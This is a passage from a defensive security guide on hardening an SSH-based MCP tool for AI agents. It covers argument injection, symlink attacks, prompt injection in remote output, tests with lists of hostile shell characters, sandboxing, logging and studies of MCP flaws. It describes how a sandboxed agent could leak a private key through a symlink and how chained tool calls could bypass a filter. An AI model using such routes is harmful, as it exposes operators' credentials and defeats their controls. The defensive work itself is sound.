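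The `-R` option of `scp` copies between two servers by logging in to the first and running `scp` there. A new tool should not use this option, which OpenSSH began to phase out in version 10.6. That version prints a warning, and a future release will ignore the option and copy through the local machine. OpenSSH is phasing it out because the first server needs credentials for the second, and because its shell may follow different quoting rules from those the client expects.

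The `sftp` program has its own command language, in which a line starting with an exclamation mark runs a local shell command. A tool that writes an `sftp` batch file must therefore not insert a value containing a line break. With an SFTP library, the tool passes each path to a function instead of writing a batch file. On the server, an operator can restrict a key to file transfers with `internal-sftp`, but before version 10.4 the server silently dropped every argument after the ninth, including any options that restricted access.

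People long disagreed about who was responsible for special characters in file names passed to rsync. In Samba's *Bug 6251* (2009), Wayne Davison argued that a remote command hidden in a file name was not a flaw in rsync, since the caller already had SSH access. Matt McCutchen replied that a script might run rsync for an untrusted caller, and suggested `--protect-args` (`-s`), which keeps file names away from the remote shell. In January 2022, the developers made rsync put backslashes before special characters (Samba's *[SCM] The rsync repository*). This protects most users, but an agent's tool is the kind of script McCutchen described, so it should still pass `-s`.

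An operator who moves only one file at a time may not need any of these programs. The dispatcher can print the file, and the tool can save the output under a filename it sets.

### Path checks and symbolic links

If the model supplies a path, checking its text isn't enough. Both `/srv/reports-old/a.csv` and `/srv/reports/../private/a.csv` begin with `/srv/reports` but are outside that directory. The tool can catch both by resolving `..` and comparing whole directory names. But only the machine that holds the files can check whether `/srv/reports/latest` is a symbolic link to somewhere else.

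Even there, someone might replace a file with a link after the check and before the program opens it. *rsync 3.5.0 released with fixes for 33 CVEs* (Tridgell, 2026) announced several flaws of this kind. In one, according to FreeBSD's list, rsync did not follow a link in the last part of a path but still followed links in the directories before it.

A tool can avoid the problem by accepting a file name instead of a path. This function, for the dispatcher, sends one report:

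```python
import shutil

def send_report(name):
    if not re.fullmatch(r"[a-z0-9][a-z0-9-]{0,60}\.csv", name):
        sys.exit("request refused")
    folder = os.open("/srv/reports", os.O_RDONLY | os.O_DIRECTORY)
    fd = os.open(name, os.O_RDONLY | os.O_NOFOLLOW, dir_fd=folder)
    with open(fd, "rb") as report:
        shutil.copyfileobj(report, sys.stdout.buffer)
```

The name can't contain a slash, so it has no directories for an attacker to replace. `O_NOFOLLOW` makes the call fail if the file is a symbolic link. The check happens as the file opens, so nobody can swap in a link between the check and the open. `O_NOFOLLOW` doesn't block hard links, so only trusted accounts should be able to write to `/srv/reports`.

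Uploads can also leak files from the operator's machine. A sandboxed agent that can't read a private key can still create a symbolic link to it in the project directory, because making a link doesn't require reading the file. If a tool outside the sandbox then uploads the directory with `scp -r`, it follows the link and sends the key to the server. The tool should upload only regular files from one fixed directory and open each with `O_NOFOLLOW`.

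### File names sent by a hostile server

During a download, the server sends the file names to the client, and a compromised server can send names that lead outside the chosen directory. `scp` compares the names it receives with those it requested, unless the caller turns this off with `-T`. rsync similarly filters the server's file list by the paths the client requested, as a patch published by Alpine Linux shows.

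These checks have had gaps, and the projects closed several of them in 2026:

| Release | Date | What a malicious server could do before the fix |
|---|---|---|
| OpenSSH 10.4 | 6 July | make `sftp host:/path .` save the file in an unexpected place |
| OpenSSH 10.4 | 6 July | write to the parent of the target directory when `scp` copied between two servers |
| rsync 3.5.0 | 12 August | write outside the destination through links, if the client used `--relative` |
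| OpenSSH 10.6 | 6 October | write outside the target directory during a recursive `sftp` copy |

INCIBE's *CVE-2026-53785* (2026) scores the rsync flaw at 6.9 out of 10. To exploit it, an attacker needs control of a server that the operator already trusts, which is uncommon. But the consequences can be serious. For example, if the attacker writes a shell startup file to the operator's machine, it runs the next time someone opens a terminal.

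Upgrading fixes the known cases, and a tool can reduce the effect of unknown ones by running the download under an account that can write only to a new, empty directory. The tool can then move the expected files out and delete the rest. With rsync, `-rt` is safer than the usual `-a`, which also recreates the server's symbolic links. If the agent later opened such a link with a tool outside the sandbox, it could read a local file chosen by the server.

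If the tool saves the output of `send_report`, the server can't influence file names. The server still controls the contents and could send an endless file, so the tool needs a size limit. `launch` decodes everything as UTF-8 text, which works for a CSV file but would damage an image or an archive.

### Remote output as untrusted text

The server's output becomes input to the model, so an access log returned by `tail_log` can contain a prompt injection even if nobody has compromised the server. File names can contain such text too. Rsync 3.5 escapes control characters in file names before writing them out, according to Linuxiac's *Rsync 3.5 File Synchronization Tool Released with 33 Security Fixes*.

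Control characters can change what a person sees when reviewing the output in a terminal, so the tool should remove all of them except tabs and line breaks. It should also return the output in a separate field, labelled with the host and the check. Neither step stops a model from following a plain English instruction in the output.

Error messages need the same treatment, because a server can send a banner before login that `ssh` prints alongside its own errors. When a connection fails, the tool can give the model a fixed message, such as "web1 did not accept the connection", and log the original text for the operator.

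## Testing the tool and limiting the damage of a missed case

`remote_check` now has one set of checks on the operator's machine and another on each server. A reviewer can read both in a few minutes but can't easily tell from the code exactly which strings reach `ssh`. A test can show this without contacting a server.

### Recording the argument vector

For the test, the author replaces `ssh` with a recorder, a small program that writes its arguments to a file and exits:

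```python
#!/usr/bin/python3 -I
import json
import os
import sys

folder = os.path.dirname(os.path.abspath(__file__))
with open(os.path.join(folder, "calls"), "a") as f:
    f.write(json.dumps(sys.argv[1:]) + "\n")
```

JSON keeps the arguments apart, so the single argument `a b` looks different from the two arguments `a` and `b`.

The tests go through the tool's main function, which connects the earlier pieces:

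```python
def remote_check(args):
    validate(args)
    return launch(args["host"], request_for(args))
```

With pytest, a common test framework for Python, two short tests cover the allowed and refused calls:

```python
WORDS = {
    "disk_usage": "disk_usage",
    "service_status": "service_status {service}",
    "tail_log": "tail_log {service} {lines}",
}

@pytest.fixture
def calls(tmp_path, monkeypatch):
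    program = tmp_path / "ssh"
    shutil.copy("recorder.py", program)
    program.chmod(0o755)
    monkeypatch.setattr(server, "SSH", str(program))
    return tmp_path / "calls"

@pytest.mark.parametrize("args", ALLOWED)
def test_allowed(calls, args):
    server.remote_check(args)
    recorded = [json.loads(line) for line in calls.read_text().splitlines()]
    remote_command = WORDS[args["check"]].format(**args)
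    assert recorded == [EXPECTED[args["host"]] + [remote_command]]

@pytest.mark.parametrize("args", REFUSED)
def test_refused(calls, args):
    with pytest.raises(ValueError):
        server.remote_check(args)
    assert not calls.exists()
```

`EXPECTED` lists every string that should come before the remote command for each host. The author should write these lists by hand, because if the test imported `SSH_OPTIONS` from the tool, someone could delete `-F none` by mistake and the test would still pass.

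The first test compares the whole argument vector because a partial check can miss an error. For example, a test that checked only that `--` was present would pass even if `--` came after the address. The second test requires both an error and no recorded calls, because a tool can start a program before it refuses a value. A Git tool would do this if it ran `git rev-parse` on a revision before checking for a leading hyphen.

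The author should also break the tool on purpose, for instance by moving `--` or accepting any host that starts with `web1`, and check that at least one test fails each time.

The saved `ssh -G` output shows how the real `ssh` interprets the vector, which the recorder can't do. The dispatcher on the server needs its own tests. It permits 2,005 requests, few enough that a test can pass every one to `argv_for` and compare the result. As written, the script runs a command as soon as a test imports it, so its last two lines need to go under `if __name__ == "__main__":`.

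### How many cases `remote_check` needs

The recorder should run for every host, check and service, with line counts of 1, 200 and 500. That makes 3 × (1 + 4 + 4 × 3) = 51 allowed calls. The other 5,964 allowed calls differ from these only in the line count, so the test can build their vectors in memory and compare them without starting a process.

For the refused calls, the author takes one valid call and spoils one value at a time:

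```python
GOOD = {"host": "web1", "check": "tail_log", "service": "nginx", "lines": 200}

def bad_values(good):
    shell = [";b", "&b", "|b", "<b", "$HOME", "`b`", "'", "*", "\n"]
    remote_shell = [" ", " b", " -V"]
    options = ["-V", "--version", "-oxyz"]
    tokens = ["%h", "%r"]
    other = ["", good.upper(), "other", None, 1, [good]]
    return [good + end for end in shell + remote_shell] + options + tokens + other

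REFUSED = [GOOD | {name: value}
           for name in ("host", "check", "service")
           for value in bad_values(GOOD[name])]
REFUSED += [GOOD | {"lines": n}
            for n in (0, 501, -1, True, "200", 200.0, None, [200])]
REFUSED += [{k: v for k, v in GOOD.items() if k != name} for name in GOOD]
REFUSED += [GOOD | {"check": "disk_usage"}, GOOD | {"check": "service_status"},
            GOOD | {"extra_options": ""}, {}, []]
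```

This gives 23 bad values for each of three parameters, 8 bad line counts, and 9 calls with the wrong set of parameters, or 86 in total. All the values are harmless if a check misses them. Many begin with an allowed value because Command Executor MCP Server failed by examining only the first word.

The recorder tests total 137, including 51 allowed calls. Although the tool only compares strings with short lists, most of the refused values will matter later, when someone replaces a list with a pattern or adds a parameter and forgets its check. Tests for a tool with a free-form host also need the values from the earlier table of host names.

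### Generated inputs and other operating systems

A fixed list covers only the mistakes its author thought of. Generated inputs can find others, but purely random strings are of little use here. A random string of four printable ASCII characters has about a 1 in 27 million chance of being one of the three hosts, so nearly every test would be an easy refusal. Small changes to valid values test the boundary better:

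```python
SPECIAL = list(";&|<>$`'\"\\*?[%@:/- \t\r\n\0") + ["\u0435", "\uff0d"]

def mutate(value):
    i = random.randrange(len(value) + 1)
    return value[:i] + random.choice(SPECIAL) + value[i + random.randrange(2):]
```

The last two characters are a Cyrillic `е` and a full-width hyphen. No valid name in `remote_check` contains any of these characters, so `validate` must refuse every result. Checking ten thousand results takes very little time. The test should print its random seed so that the author can reproduce a failure, and any value that gets through should be added to the fixed list.

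This test will probably find nothing in a tool with closed sets, but it is much more useful for a tool that quotes a path for the remote shell. The test can run the quoted line in a real shell, with the recorder in place of `df`, and compare the arguments the recorder receives with the original strings. The author should repeat it with every shell the servers use.

The tests also need to run on every operating system the tool supports. On Windows, the recorder has to be a compiled program, since a batch file would run through `cmd.exe`. The short environment in `launch` may also fail there, because some Windows programs can't start without the `SystemRoot` variable.

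### Finding code that skips the check

None of these tests would cover a second function that starts `ssh` on its own. GitPython had such a gap until August 2026. Its function for listing commits, `iter_items`, refused dangerous options, but `Commit.count` passed any options it received to `git rev-list`. One of those options names an output file, which Git empties before doing anything else. According to an advisory in GCVE's *Improper Neutralization of Argument Delimiters in a Command ('Argument Injection')*, an application that forwarded a user's options to `count` could therefore lose the contents of any file it had permission to write.

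The flaw was moderate, because an attacker had to control the name of an option and couldn't choose what went into the file. But GitPython's developers had already fixed the same mistake in two other functions, `iter_commits` and `blame`, and missed this one. The reporter showed this by passing the same option to a fixed function, which raised an error, and to the missed one, which emptied a test file. Version 3.1.56 fixed the flaw.

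To find such gaps, a reviewer should start from the code that launches programs and trace the arguments back to their source. Searching for `subprocess` is not enough, because many other functions can run a command. The scanner in *VIPER-MCP* (Sun, Kang and colleagues, 2026) looks for 57 such functions in Python, including some in libraries such as Fabric and pexpect, and 14 in JavaScript.

Scanners can help with the tracing, but they rely on their own assumptions. *Agent Audit* (2026) describes one that follows a tool's parameters to calls such as `subprocess.run`. If it finds `isinstance` or `shlex.quote` along the way, it cuts its confidence in the finding to a fifth. A type check alone can therefore lower a real flaw's ranking.

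Python can also report process starts while the tests run:

```python
starts = []
EVENTS = {"subprocess.Popen", "os.system", "os.exec", "os.spawn", "os.posix_spawn"}

def watch(event, args):
    if event in EVENTS:
        starts.append(args[0])

sys.addaudithook(watch)
```

If each test clears `starts` first, the list must be empty after a refused call and contain only the recorder's path after an allowed one. This check catches a function that hard-codes `/usr/bin/ssh`, which the recorder would miss, but only if a test calls that function. To cover functions that no test calls, a simpler rule allows only one file in the project to import `subprocess`, and a test fails if another file does.

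### How common these flaws are

Several 2026 studies count flaws in MCP servers, but the largest numbers are mostly unconfirmed scanner reports. In *MCP-in-SoS*, Kumar, Srikanteswara and colleagues (2026) ran static analysis on 222 popular Python servers and found at least one weakness in 191 of them (86%). Missing authorization was the most common finding, and command injection was not among the top five.

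Zha, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Smith in Action*, tested how many such reports are real. Their own scanner, SCAN-MCP, produced 27,123 reports on 10,121 servers, including 8,669 for injection of some kind. They then ran it and four alternatives on a sample of 100 servers and tried the reported attacks in isolated virtual machines:

| Scanner | Reports | Confirmed | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
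| SCAN-MCP | 150 | 124 | 83% |
| A language model reading the raw code | 126 | 64 | 51% |
| AI-Infra-Guard (Tencent) | 191 | 70 | 37% |
| Semgrep | 141 | 27 | 19% |
| mcp-scanner (Cisco) | 2 | 0 | 0% |

Some unconfirmed reports may be correct, because the researchers couldn't always set up the login or storage service that an attack needed. SCAN-MCP missed 43 confirmed flaws that AI-Infra-Guard found, so a clean result from one scanner is weak evidence of safety.

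Sun and colleagues found 106 previously unknown flaws in 39,884 repositories, counting only those they had triggered through a working agent. That rate, one flaw per 376 repositories, is a minimum because their scanner covers only three kinds of flaw and can test only servers it can start. Of the 66 entries in their published list, 34 are command injection, including one in Command Executor MCP Server. The scanner missed 10 of 130 servers with known flaws, but it had discovered 67 of those flaws itself. If all 10 misses were among the other 63, it missed about 16% of the flaws found by other people. Two other scanners wrongly flagged 24.6% and 43.1% of another 130 servers, in which experts had found no such flaw.

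A scanner also produces false alarms if it ignores checks that already work. *Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions* (2026) describes a scanner for automated GitHub workflows that use AI agents. Of its 519 reports, 496 were real flaws. Without its analysis of existing checks, the scanner produced 881 reports for the same 496 flaws.

Published vulnerability records are a better guide to which mistakes matter. Shi, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions*, collected 53 known flaws in 45 servers, and 27 of the flaws were command injection. He, Patel and Wang (2026), in *Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities*, narrowed 119 CVE records to the 24 that concerned MCP. Seven of those were command injection, and the researchers traced 18 of the 24 to weak input validation.

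None of these studies gives a separate figure for argument injection, so the share of servers with it is unknown. He et al. even count the argument injection in mcp-server-git as command injection. A scanner that looks only for shell calls will miss argument injection.

*Exposed by Design* (Padilla, 2026) tested 414 live servers on the public internet and reported 68 flaws of all kinds, as well as 687 tools that offered shell commands without access controls. These figures don't apply to a local server such as `remote_check`, which accepts no connections from the internet.

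Shi and colleagues found that 4 of the 41 fixes they examined left the flaw exploitable, so every fix needs a test with a harmless version of the reported value. Zha and colleagues confirmed 19 attacks that needed several tools in sequence. In their main example, one tool rejects commands that contain forbidden text, but another can write that text into a script, which the first tool then runs. None of the 19 attacks worked when the researchers called only the last tool in each sequence, so testing tools one at a time can miss such attacks.

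`remote_check` would have the same weakness if another tool could edit its table of hosts. The operator can test this by asking the agent to create an empty file in `/opt/remote_check` with each of its tools. Every attempt should fail.

### Containing the tool process

Tests can't rule out a missed case, so the operator should also limit what `remote_check` could do if an unsafe value got through. The most useful step is to run it under its own account, here called `remotecheck`. The agent, which runs as the user, then can't read the SSH key. On Linux, a rule for `sudo` can let the user `alice` start the tool under that account:

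```
alice ALL=(remotecheck) NOPASSWD: /opt/remote_check/run ""
```

The empty quotation marks stop `alice` from adding arguments. Root owns `run`, a short script that starts `server.py`. Other programs that `alice` runs can start the tool too, but they can make only the permitted calls.

A separate account also makes it easy to restrict the network, because the Linux firewall can filter connections by the account that opens them:

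```
table inet remote_check {
  chain output {
    type filter hook output priority 0; policy accept;
    meta skuid "remotecheck" ip daddr { 192.0.2.11, 192.0.2.12 } tcp dport 22 accept
    meta skuid "remotecheck" ip daddr 192.0.2.13 tcp dport 2222 accept
    meta skuid "remotecheck" reject
  }
}
```

The tool can now reach only three addresses, and the operator's own machine is not one of them. It doesn't need to look up names because the table of hosts contains numeric addresses.

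A sandbox can restrict files as well. Anthropic's sandbox runtime, `srt`, which is a research preview, runs a whole process, such as a single MCP server, in the kind of sandbox that Claude Code uses for shell commands. By default the process has no network access and can write only to a few runtime directories. The operator should name the settings file with `--settings`, because `srt` then will not start if the file is missing. Without that option, if the default file is missing, `srt` silently starts with its built-in limits.

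Plain `ssh`, which `remote_check` uses, presumably can't connect from inside this sandbox either. A fixed `ProxyCommand` could route the connection through the runtime's proxy, but a separate account and a firewall are simpler. `srt` better suits tools that need no network, such as one that runs `git log`. Starting the whole agent with `srt claude` doesn't solve the problem, because the agent and its MCP servers then share one boundary, which would have to let both reach the key and the remote hosts.

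*Towards Practically-Secure Tools for AI Agents* (Adam, Lu and colleagues, 2026) argues that a sandbox around a whole tool server can't adapt to what the user wants from a particular call, because its policy is fixed. The paper proposes a small sandbox around each risky operation, with code analysis to confirm that the developer hasn't left any operation unsandboxed. That would help a server with many different tools, but `remote_check` needs the same three hosts on every call, so a fixed policy suits it.

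### The remote account and its key

On the servers, the `monitor` account should be able to read the four logs and little else. It needs no `sudo` rights and no write access outside its home directory. An attacker who exploited a flaw in the dispatcher could then read some files but couldn't change the server's configuration.

A key that expires limits the damage from theft. Instead of listing the tool's key, each server can trust a certificate authority, which signs the key for an hour at a time. The entry in `authorized_keys` keeps the forced command:

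```
restrict,cert-authority,command="/usr/local/lib/remote_check/dispatch" ssh-ed25519 CA_PUBLIC_KEY
```

A scheduled job then renews the certificate:

```
ssh-keygen -s ca_key -I remote_check -n monitor -V -5m:+1h web1.pub
```

The five minutes allow for clocks that differ slightly. `ssh` finds the certificate automatically if the file is next to the private key. According to OpenSSH, `ssh-keygen` before version 10.6 could be wrong by up to an hour when it converted dates across a clock change, which matters for a certificate that is valid for such a short time.

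The certificate authority's key must be on a different machine, since anyone who has it can sign new certificates. For three read-only checks behind a forced command, using certificates may be more work than it saves. It becomes worthwhile if the tool can restart services or if many people run copies of it.

### Logging what ran

The tool should write a log entry before it starts `ssh`, so that the entry exists even if the tool crashes. Each entry needs the time, the arguments from the model and the complete argument vector as a JSON list. JSON escapes line breaks, so a value that contains one can't create a fake second entry. After the call, the tool adds the exit status and the amount of output.

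The tool should log refused calls too. A single unknown host is probably the model's mistake, but a series of values with semicolons or leading hyphens suggests that something the agent read contains a prompt injection. The `remotecheck` account should own the log so that the agent can't edit it.

The dispatcher can also log each request on the server. If a request appears in the server's log but not in the tool's, someone has used the key without the tool.

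### When to ask a person

Approval adds little to `remote_check`, because the operator has already accepted every permitted call. It is more useful for a tool that restarts services, since restarting them on a valid but wrong host could cause an outage.

The user can catch that mistake if the prompt makes the choice obvious. Adam and colleagues note that permission prompts assume the user understands what a shell command will do, so this one also states the effect:

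```
Restart nginx on web1 (192.0.2.11)
Open connections to this server will drop.
```

The software that displays the approval prompt should build it from the checked values that the tool will use, not from the model's description of the call. It must show every value in full, make control characters and unusual letters visible, and let the user open the exact argument vector. Approval should cover only that call, and the user has to approve again if the arguments change afterwards.

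The tool can't rely on someone seeing a permission prompt, because a user can start Claude Code with `--dangerously-skip-permissions`, which turns off most of them. Anthropic warns that only the isolation boundary then protects the system. A restart tool should not be available in such sessions.

### Keeping up with fixes

In its notes for version 10.6, OpenSSH reported several cases in which AI tools found a security bug and a different researcher then found it independently. Its developers concluded that attackers can probably find the same bugs, and they now release fixes more often instead of saving them for the next planned version.

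*OpenSSH 10.6p2 released* (Hansteen, 2026) reproduces Damien Miller's announcement of 5 November, which OpenSSH made one day after learning of a critical flaw. The flaw let an attacker bypass password authentication on Linux systems that use the musl C library without PAM, such as Alpine Linux. Miller wrote that AI agents had recently rediscovered bugs "sometimes within hours", and that keeping a flaw secret for long mainly helps attackers.

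OpenSSH's developers give no figures, but they see the reports as they arrive. Given their experience, the usual pace of repair looks slow. In the study by Shi and colleagues, developers of MCP servers took an average of 37.3 days to fix a reported flaw. A forced command wouldn't have protected a server from the November bug either, because the attacker didn't need the tool's key.

The operator should install OpenSSH updates within days, on both the servers and the machine that runs the tool, and then repeat the tests and the `ssh -G` comparison. Turning off password logins on the servers removes a whole class of OpenSSH flaws. The tool's author can also use a current model to look for holes in `remote_check`. The OpenSSH developers welcome AI reports but note that many have no security impact, so a person still has to reproduce each finding.

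### Reviewer's checklist

The tool's author should be able to justify every "no".

1. Does every parameter accept only listed values, or a format that the whole string must match?
2. Does the tool refuse a bad value without trying to repair it?
3. Does a single function start every program, with a fixed path and environment and no shell?
4. Does an option terminator come before the first value that the model could influence?
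5. Does `ssh` ignore the user's configuration and refuse unknown host keys?
6. Does the server limit the key to a forced command that checks the request again?
7. Do the tests compare the exact vector with one that a person wrote?
8. Do the tests confirm, on every supported system, that a refused call starts no process?
9. Does the tool run under its own account, with its key and code out of the agent's reach?
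10. Does a firewall or sandbox limit the tool to the listed hosts?
11. Does the log contain every vector and every refusal, in a file that the agent can't edit?
12. Does someone install OpenSSH updates within days and then run the tests again?
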